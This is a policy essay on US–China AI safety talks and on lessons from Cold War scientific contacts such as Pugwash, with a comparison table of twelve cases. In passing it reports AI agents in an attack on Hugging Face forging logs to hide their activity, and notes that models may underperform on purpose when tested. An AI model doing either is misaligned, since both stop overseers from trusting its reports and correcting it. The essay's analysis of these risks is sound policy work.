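The two governments have held at least one session of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He held a first session during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The White House's reference to the "next" exchange is consistent with this. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as the inaugural ones, perhaps because the September session was easy to miss. It took place during tariff negotiations, and neither government has published more than a sentence or two about what was said.

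The two sides then set 27 November for the second session, as 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that month. There is firm evidence for only one session.

The evidence for the incident channel is thinner. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he did not say that it was working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that there was no public information about who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Governments don't always publicize such arrangements, so the line may already be staffed, but there is no published evidence that it is.

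Previous hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the Chinese military did not answer the American defence secretary's call during the balloon dispute of 2023. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre told The Straits Times that an AI channel requires only shared vulnerabilities, not mutual trust. He suggested named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures.

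Sun is probably right that two governments can want a channel without trusting each other, but it is harder for them to believe what they hear through it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, doubted that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries, the other government could show that it had not ordered an attack. An attacker would give the same explanation as an honest government, that its agents had got loose. The Americans and Chinese who met in Thailand in 2024 had come to a similar conclusion in their exercise with a faulty weapon.

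A warning would be more believable if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything and included the technical details needed to stop the agents. An attacker would be reluctant to supply those details because they would end the attack. But only the developer is likely to have them early, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, complained that the plan had no role for private companies. In the July attack on Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models tried to hide their activity by forging logs. If something similar happened to a Chinese target, the White House could pass on a warning only after the company had understood what its agents were doing and told the government.

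### Why the talks happened

Mythos is a more likely origin of the talks than the attack on Hugging Face, which came in July, after Trump and Xi had discussed a dialogue in May. By May Bessent was warning that AI could enable large-scale attacks on American banks, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted that month in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Singer expected Chinese models to catch up soon, which gave Washington a reason to talk while it was still ahead. Officials and people in the industry thought the American lead had grown from about six months to between nine months and a year. Kyle Chan of Brookings later argued that Trump's confidence in this lead made him more willing to allow the talks.

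The attack probably influenced the form of the agreement. In the reports of 2026, the alert system appears only in September, after months of news about runaway agents. In the week before Reuters reported the planned talks, China's internet regulator had also publicly warned of "extreme" risks of losing control of AI. But the idea of a channel for accidents was older. Unofficial groups had worked since at least 2024 on how to investigate AI accidents and what counts as an incident. Officials who wanted a channel quickly could have found much of the groundwork done, though nobody involved has said that they did.

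The people and the occasion for the AI dialogue came from trade diplomacy. Bessent and He lead the trade talks, and the commerce ministry places the AI dialogue formally under their trade mechanism. In September the dialogue was one of eight points in a package that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Sources told The Korea Times that Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major result to present at the leaders' summit. That makes the dialogue a less reliable sign of concern about AI, because a government that wanted only a successful summit would also have agreed to it. The link to the trade talks also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that currently runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

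Unofficial contact played a smaller part. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals, according to an anonymous source in the same Reuters report. He was conveying the US government's ideas, so this is not a case of experts changing a government's position. His discussions may still have helped officials avoid a repeat of the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the two delegations had come to discuss different things. Officials and experts also discussed limits on AI at the Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August.

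Influence may have run in the other direction in one case. In May, Singer proposed that the two governments begin with how to test models for extreme risks. In November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Singer works for the institution that hosted the Singapore meeting, and officials could have read his article. But others had recommended the same subject for years, and Bessent did not credit anyone.

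The Singapore request does not seem to have changed any decision. It alarmed the National Security Council, but Anthropic's ban was already in place and Trump went to Beijing anyway. If it had an effect, it probably made American officials warier of what Chinese delegates want from such meetings.

### Unverifiable promises and the fear of containment

American sceptics object that nobody can check whether China keeps its promises. Sullivan's remark that algorithms are harder to count than missiles applies here too, and CAISI's tests of downloaded models don't show how a developer behaves before release. Washington could investigate the incidents that Beijing reports, but it wouldn't know how many Beijing had withheld.

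This is a good reason to refuse any bargain in which the United States gives up something it can't get back. Singer, who favours the talks, rejects "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The chips would stay in China even if China broke its commitments. But the objection is much weaker against exchanging warnings and test methods, because a true warning is useful to the receiver even if the sender is cheating on something else. Sceptics can reply that such exchanges create a false sense of security, which is a fair worry when nobody is known to staff the channel.

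The Chinese fear that Americans talk about safety to hold China back. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development and saying that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". Beijing took this as a call to curb its industry, and the foreign ministry objected, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. A blog linked to Chinese state media had already insisted that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models.

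Equal treatment could mean that both countries accept the same maximum level of capability or that both slow down by the same amount. Under a shared maximum, the leader would have to stop first and the other could catch up, while an equal slowdown would keep the leader ahead. A Chinese negotiator who asks for equal limits and an American who offers them may therefore have opposite arrangements in mind.

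American actions in November gave the Chinese fear some support. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI dialogue, so his department was offering Beijing cooperation on safety while helping to restrict its access to computing power. After the summit, The Straits Times reported, he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

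None of this means that the Americans invented the risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on American models, so the attack is a poor example for anyone trying to raise alarm about China. Chinese officials have also questioned whether the United States regulates its own models enough. They have a point, since Trump's June order set up only a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and by early September his administration had not published the criteria. At Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The statement committed him to very little, but he would have had no need to include it if his government thought the whole subject was an American trick.

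### What the rules allow

Present rules hinder most of the contact that an American company and a Chinese laboratory might want. A Chinese evaluator can't lawfully open an Anthropic account from Beijing, and so would need an exception to get even a paying customer's ordinary access. In June, Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to give even its trusted partners access to Mythos 5.

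Export controls cover more than chip shipments, because American law also treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Published research is exempt, so an engineer can discuss a published safety test with a Chinese colleague but needs legal advice before explaining how an unreleased model works. The November rule adds a practical obstacle, because a Chinese team that wants to rerun a large American test may need to rent chips in a data centre abroad.

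Singer would keep some subjects out of the official talks as well. He suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but he thinks they should not reveal the prompts that draw sensitive data out of a model or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into it. He wants the US government to consult the companies on what can be shared, while allowing for the companies' own interests. This is sensible, though the companies with the most advanced models would have the most reason to restrict what is shared.

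China has also been adding restrictions. It blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, and now requires its AI start-ups to get government approval before taking American investment. In August officials were considering putting American AI companies on a restricted list if Washington penalised Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. A listing might make Chinese researchers more reluctant to meet those companies' staff.

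The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained there. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. This may be one reason why so many of these conversations are held in Geneva, Munich or Singapore. It also means that an American engineer who tells a Chinese colleague something informally should assume that the Chinese government will hear about it. Nobody can be as confident that the US government will hear what a Chinese colleague says in return.

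## What separated lasting signals from cosmetic engagement

An exchange changed a government's policy only if the policy would have been different without it. Researchers have to infer what would have happened otherwise, which is especially hard for a famous claim about Pugwash. According to Matthew Evangelista, American scientists convinced Soviet colleagues at Pugwash meetings in the 1960s that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous, and those colleagues helped convince the Soviet leadership. If he is right, these unofficial talks helped produce one of the main arms control agreements of the Cold War, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the two countries agreed to limit such defences.

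### Did Pugwash change Soviet policy on missile defence?

The treaty first allowed each country two sites with interceptor missiles, then only one from 1974. It stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, so the Soviet decision outlasted later crises. The dispute is about what led to that decision.

The Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because a rival could respond cheaply by building more warheads. They also argued that defences would make a crisis more dangerous by giving each government a reason to fire first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has 1,000 warheads and enough interceptors to stop 250. In a full attack, 750 warheads would get through. But a country that struck first and destroyed 700 of its rival's warheads would face only 300 in reply, and its interceptors would stop all but 50 of those.

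Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* breaks Evangelista's claim into steps and tests each one. American scientists had worked out the argument before they took it to Pugwash, so the meetings spread the idea but did not create it. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) likewise credits a community of American experts with a key role in making nuclear arms control an internationally shared idea. The idea had an easy route into the American government. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner among the members of a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960, and all three later worked in the White House.

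There is good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was apparently deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings were the reason. Rani doubts that reading American journals would have worked as well, because the journals discussed missile defence in terms of American interests.

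The evidence about the leaders is much thinner. Soviet scientists had access to them, but there is hardly any record of what the scientists said. In 1967 a scientist and a military official on the Soviet delegation disagreed about missile defence at a conference, which caught the leaders' attention. The Soviet government itself later used the argument about stability but, as Rani points out, it may have adopted the Americans' terms only to show it was willing to negotiate.

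Several explanations do not depend on the scientists. American officials who favoured limits made the same argument directly to Soviet leaders, before and during the official talks. Those leaders also wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations. Evangelista himself lists cost among the other influences on Moscow, and quotes Khrushchev's 1960 remark that missiles "are not cucumbers" and that a country needs only so many. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's American supporters also had mixed motives, pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage at once.

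The strongest rival explanation is that Soviet leaders gave up almost nothing by signing. Their missile defence projects had gone badly, and by the time of the talks they may have concluded that no useful system was possible. Rani thinks it about equally likely that all the technical advisers were pessimistic by then or that some were still hopeful. If all were pessimistic, the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway, but she thinks the scientists' warnings were crucial if some were still hopeful.

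Her estimate implies that the chance Pugwash was decisive is at most about one half, and lower if the leaders could have learned enough from American officials. She still calls the case "a big win for Track II diplomacy", which a commenter on her post found hard to reconcile with even odds. The objection is reasonable, though even a modest chance of having been decisive for such a treaty would be valuable to a philanthropist deciding what to fund. That chance is not enough to count the contact as a durable signal, because nobody can trace the leaders' decision to it.

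The technical explanation still leaves some role for scientists, since leaders need them to judge whether a system will work. In the 1980s, as von Hippel and colleagues describe, a committee founded by Velikhov advised Moscow not to copy Reagan's missile defence programme and to rely on much cheaper countermeasures. Soviet physicists in the 1960s could likewise have told their leaders that missile defence was both futile and dangerous, though only the warning about danger would have owed much to Pugwash.

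### What evidence would settle it

Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably affected the climate and may also have influenced policy directly. Messages of support from heads of state are reasonable evidence that Pugwash had standing. To show direct influence, a historian would want some of the following:

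- a record of the government's position before the contact, which shows that the idea was new to it
- a document in which a leader or adviser uses the idea and says where it came from
- a detail in the policy that could hardly have come from anywhere else
- signs that the rival explanations would have led to a different decision, or to the same one at a different time

For missile defence, the most useful find would be a technical assessment written for the Soviet leaders around 1970. If it was optimistic, the leaders gave up something they thought valuable, and the scientists' warnings would be a much better explanation of why they did so. But many of the relevant papers are still classified. Evangelista reports in Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a 1994 interview (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*) that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

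He did find a report on Pugwash's first fifteen years, drafted in 1972 for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. It claims that governments used several Pugwash proposals in treaties. The physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, whose papers include the report, counted the ABM Treaty among six agreements that resulted. However, he was a leading member of Pugwash describing its achievements to his own institution, and his claim about any one treaty is less convincing because his list ranges from nuclear testing to weapons on the seabed.

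A distinctive argument would be better evidence of influence than a general worry about stability, which could have come from any American magazine. When Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists visited Moscow in April 1985, his hosts were saying that there could be no disarmament while "Star Wars", Reagan's missile defence programme, continued. Stone told them they had this backwards, because Americans would stop supporting the programme if disarmament went ahead. In 1987 Moscow signed a treaty to abolish intermediate-range missiles although Star Wars was still under way. That doesn't prove that anybody in the Kremlin listened to Stone, but his argument was unusual enough to look for in Soviet records.

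### Twelve cases and six conditions

Six conditions might plausibly explain why some contacts had lasting effects:

- **Check:** the contact produced a result that the other side could check for itself.
- **Cost:** taking part would have cost an insincere state more than it could gain.
- **Demand:** a decision-maker on each side wanted the answer.
- **Route:** somebody could take the result to a decision-maker.
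- **Repetition:** the same people met again and again.
- **Cover:** the law allowed the contact, and politicians could defend it in public.

In the table, "part" means a condition held only on one side or to a limited extent. A question mark means the evidence is thin or a reasonable person could disagree.

| Case | Check | Cost | Demand | Route | Repetition | Cover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
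| T-3 measurement, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting |
| Soviet and American weapons laboratories, 1988–94 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from late 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting |
| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986–87 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Some effect, hard to separate |
| Pugwash and missile defence, 1964–72 | Part | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Part | Lasting treaty, influence unproven |
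| Academies' dialogue and China's test ban signature, 1988–96 | No | No? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| Chinese and American weapons laboratories, 1990–99 | Part | Yes | Part? | Yes | Yes | No | Broken off |
| US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy, 2004–19 | No | No? | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Informative, no decision traced |
| Soviet doctors' tour, 1988 | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes | Cosmetic |
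| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, from 2019 | No | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | No | No? | ? | Part? | Yes | Yes | Cosmetic so far |
| AI companies in Geneva, 2023 | No | No? | ? | Yes? | Part | ? | Cosmetic on the public record |
| Request for Mythos in Singapore, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No? | No | No decision changed |

The two clearly lasting cases meet all six conditions, but some of the conditions are very common. Two cases drawn at random from the twelve would both have a route five times in six, and both would have repetition just over half the time, so it means little that the lasting cases share these. Both would have a fully checkable result only one time in 22. The figure is one in eleven for cost and the same for demand. Check, cost and demand are therefore the better candidates for what separated lasting signals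 from cosmetic ones, while cover falls in between, at about one in three.

Several contacts achieved little despite being well connected. The doctors' tour had official approval and an audience that included government scientists. The dialogue on nuclear strategy brought many of the same people together for fifteen years at the Pentagon's expense. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may meet as many as four conditions, but its members have had nothing to measure, and a government with bad intentions could have sent much the same delegation. A route to government seems necessary, but it does not ensure that the information passed along it is useful.

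The history of the weapons laboratories shows the importance of demand most clearly. The US government did almost nothing about Soviet offers of joint work until the Soviet Union was about to dissolve, and then it acted within days. The people and the offers had hardly changed, but the energy secretary now wanted an answer. Much else changed that winter, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of demand, but it is more convincing than a count of entries in a table.

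The influence of the seismic stations also varied, but between audiences rather than over time. The stations had some effect on Gorbachev, who wanted foreign monitoring, and on some members of Congress, who wanted proof that a test ban could work. They had no visible effect on the policy of the Reagan administration, which did not want a test ban.

The exchange between Chinese and American weapons laboratories lacked political cover, and accusations of spying ended it in 1999, although the joint work was still as useful. The private seismic project survived a hostile administration because it needed only a few permits, so exchanges that require more from the state need more political cover.

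Verifiability and sacrifice by the sender nearly always occur together in these cases, so it is hard to say which matters more, but in principle they serve different purposes. A government that wants to know what a rival can do needs a result it can check, and CAISI gets one from an open-weight model without any contact. If it wants to know what the rival intends, it should look for an act that a dishonest state would have avoided. The 1990 visit to Lop Nur was such an act, even though the visitors could measure very little there.

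If Evangelista is right, Pugwash belongs with the lasting cases, and a costly signal can't be a general requirement, because the Americans gave up nothing by making their argument. The argument probably didn't need to be costly because it was more an explanation than a signal. A Soviet physicist could work out for himself whether interceptors favour the side that shoots first, without having to trust an American, which is why Pugwash is rated "part" for check in the table. Trust still helped, in Rani's view, because it made the Soviet participants more confident that the Americans sincerely thought limits were in the Soviet interest. The cost condition therefore applies to claims about what a state has or intends, while an explanation of how something works, such as how an AI model might deceive its testers, can spread without meeting it.

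### Does it matter whether the contact was planned?

Whether a contact was planned doesn't predict what came of it. The British measurement of the T-3 and the doctors' tour were both planned. The Soviet weapons designers had come to Nevada to verify a treaty, and it was in a mess hall there that they first proposed joint experiments. The Chinese request for Mythos also came up on an occasion arranged for something else, but it changed nothing.

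In the lasting cases, somebody with authority turned an offer into a project with a date, a budget and permission from both states. When Hecker asked Curtis for money to protect Russian plutonium, he got it at that meeting and signed contracts within months. Pavlovskii's 1989 letter was just as sincere an offer, but Fowler had no way to answer it. Velikhov's suggestion in Copenhagen, which was unplanned at least on the American side, would probably have come to nothing if von Hippel hadn't spent the following months looking for a partner.

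One advantage of unplanned contact is that it can produce offers no official would have put on an agenda. Nobody can say how often this happens, because people remember the conversations that led to treaties and forget the rest. A government hoping to benefit from chance meetings would do better to make sure somebody can answer an offer quickly than to arrange more receptions.

### Research on transfer and advice to organisers

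Most research on how ideas pass from unofficial talks to governments concerns talks in the Middle East. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) compared four initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians, on water and on Jerusalem, and found similarities in what they contributed to negotiations. Water is a fairly technical subject and Jerusalem an intensely symbolic one, so this is some evidence that a technical agenda does not by itself make a dialogue more useful to officials. This fits the table, where the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the AI safety dialogues discussed technical matters for years without producing anything the other side could measure.

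In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) give the most detailed advice for organisers of such meetings on AI. They draw on Pugwash, two other precedents, practitioners' handbooks and their own experience. One handbook is by Peter Jones, who has run many unofficial dialogues. He recalls two groups that were stuck because each thought its own side's politics was messy and the other's orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out. He also suggests that a working group of Indian and Pakistani submariners might agree where a group with mixed backgrounds would not, because they share the experience of serving on submarines.

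Much of the advice to organisers is to let the same people meet more than once, invite well-connected participants, choose neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, and avoid partisan money. The Pugwash conferences, for example, lost credibility in the United States because their early patron, Cyrus Eaton, seemed too friendly to communism, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks.

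Guest and colleagues say much less about whether a signal can be checked or what the sender gives up by making it. They recommend technical discussions mainly because people find it easier to cooperate on questions that have right answers. They also advise organisers to favour conceptual subjects over technical specifics, so that nobody learns how to build more powerful AI. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the talks less informative, because participants give up nothing by discussing a concept and there is usually no way to check whether their laboratories act on it. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing a result to share that reveals little technical detail, such as whether a model passed an agreed test.

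Their advice on confidentiality has a similar drawback. Participants speak more freely if nobody may reveal who said what, but the same rule makes it nearly impossible to show later that an idea came from the meeting. Organisers could keep a sealed record of who proposed what and open it after ten or twenty years. They could also be more open from the start. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. The main organiser, Paul Berg, thought that inviting journalists had made the results more legitimate because the meeting did not look secret. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from it, although the organisers did not have to deal with rival states.

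Kimmel's poll is useful because one of its two groups had negotiated officially with Beijing under Obama, Trump or Biden. Like the Track 2 participants, these negotiators broadly thought cooperation on AI safety was valuable, but they were more pessimistic about its chances.

The negotiators gave only two topics better than even odds, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Both do fairly well on the six conditions. Presidents Biden and Xi had already shown some demand for an agreement on nuclear risk. Anyone can check whether a software flaw exists and whether a repair works, and a government that reports a flaw gives up the chance to exploit it. The negotiators may have had other reasons for their odds, and Kimmel cautions that the software work would require close cooperation.

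Experience also supports their pessimism. When Xi visited Washington in 2015, the two governments promised not to support hacking intended to steal trade secrets and give their companies an advantage. Both leaders backed the promise, so it had as much political cover and as direct a route to policy as any agreement could have. But it was unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and it did not last. Official agreements, like unofficial meetings, can fail because their results can't be checked.

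### How far to trust the comparison

Six present-or-absent conditions allow 64 combinations, and twelve cases can cover at most 12 of them. The outcomes were also known before anyone filled in the table, which makes it easy to see demand where something happened and miss it where nothing did. Changing two or three of the uncertain entries would make demand look less distinctive. The check condition would be less affected, because most of the cases that lack it lack it completely.

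The selection of cases is a bigger problem, because people write histories of contacts that seem to have worked. A doctoral student commenting on Rani's post warned her about choosing Pugwash because it was a success, and she replied that she wanted to know how much good such talks can do at their best. That is a sound answer for her purpose, but it makes Pugwash weak evidence about the average dialogue. The failures in the table are not typical either, since they were all important enough for somebody to record.

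Much of the evidence comes from people who organised or attended the meetings. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton) relies on practitioners' reflections about their own work with Israelis and Palestinians. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American AI policy specialists, travelled to China in the spring of 2026 to discuss loss of control, and reported in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that there was a basis for structured talks. They may well be right, but they were assessing the results of their own trip.

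The writers also rely on one another's work. Kraft and colleagues call Evangelista's book the only in-depth study of the Soviet Pugwash group in its international setting, and Rani took most of her evidence from it. Open Philanthropy, a funder, relied on a literature review it had commissioned when it found a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced politics. If three favourable assessments all rest largely on one historian's work in the same incomplete archives, they are much weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

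Nuclear tests are also easier to measure than software. An explosion has one yield, the same physics applies in both countries, and a bomb can't behave differently when observed, so a check would settle a dispute about yield permanently. An AI model's score depends on the testers' prompts and tools, and the model may underperform on purpose. Its developer can also release a new version soon after the test, so a check might settle a dispute about the model for only a month or two.

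China also differs from the Soviet Union. Evangelista points out that the Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, which made restraint attractive, while China's has been growing relative to America's. Few Soviet scientists met Americans, which gave those who did special standing, but thousands of Chinese researchers have American colleagues. He leaves open whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders, and whether those leaders could overrule the security establishment on scientists' advice.

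### Questions for an official

An official who has to decide whether to support an AI exchange could turn the conditions into questions:

1. What will we be able to check for ourselves when it is over?
2. What would the other government lose by agreeing if it had something to hide?
3. Which official on each side wants the result, and for which decision?
4. Who will take the result to that official, and by what date?
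5. Will the same people meet again, even if relations get worse?
6. Which law permits the exchange, and who will defend it if a newspaper reports it?
7. What do we believe today that the result could change?

The last question is for later historians and the official's successor. If the government writes down its view before the exchange, they can tell afterwards whether the exchange changed it.

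Kimmel proposes a working group on threats where American and Chinese interests generally align, such as the use of AI models to make biological or chemical weapons. It would start with "low-cost information sharing" and move to real technical and political cooperation. The group would be part of the official talks, but Kimmel wants companies, academics and safety organisations to help set its agenda.

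There is demand for the proposal, at least in Washington, where Semafor reported that one of Bessent's stated aims is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On the Chinese side, *China, US launch AI dialogue* reports that Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February 2026, but she is a former vice foreign minister and no longer makes the decisions. An American official should find out who in Beijing would use the group's findings before agreeing to a second meeting.

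Even with officials as members, the new group could struggle to connect technical findings to policy decisions. Asia Society finds that neither government has a structure that combines the skill to test models with authority over national security and diplomacy. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts. If the new group were staffed the same way, an American finding about biological safeguards might not reach anyone in Beijing who could judge it. Each government should therefore name a technical lead as well as a diplomat.

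A standing group would bring the same people together repeatedly, although its future would depend on a trade truce due to expire in January 2027. It would have the leaders' approval, but that might not protect it for long. Semafor found doubts about the talks among American politicians in both parties. If the group's work was secret, it would be hard to rebut an accusation that it had helped China with biology. The companies would need written permission for anything they disclosed.

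The first stage fails two tests, because neither side can check the other's claims and sharing requires little sacrifice. A Chinese official could describe his country's controls on dangerous biology questions without the Americans learning whether the controls work, and vice versa. A dishonest government would gladly share on these terms. Kimmel acknowledges that both sides may want to talk and do nothing, because a meeting gives them something to announce at a summit and makes them look responsible.

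This is a reason to change the proposal rather than reject it. The governments could agree at the outset that by the third meeting each team will test whether one released model from each country refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. Both teams would commit to their results before comparing them. A year later they could repeat the test on an unreleased model, on the developer's premises, and report only whether it passed. An honest government would lose little, while one whose developers had no working safeguards would have good reason to find an excuse to avoid the test. If Beijing or Washington agreed to talk but refused ever to set a date for the test, the other would learn something from the refusal.

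The group could also begin with the other option the negotiators favoured, exchanging repairs for flaws in open-source software that both countries use. Each side could check every repair within days. Either government might keep the most useful flaws to itself, so the exchange would be weak evidence of its intentions. But some of the software would be safer afterwards, even if the talks ended the following week.
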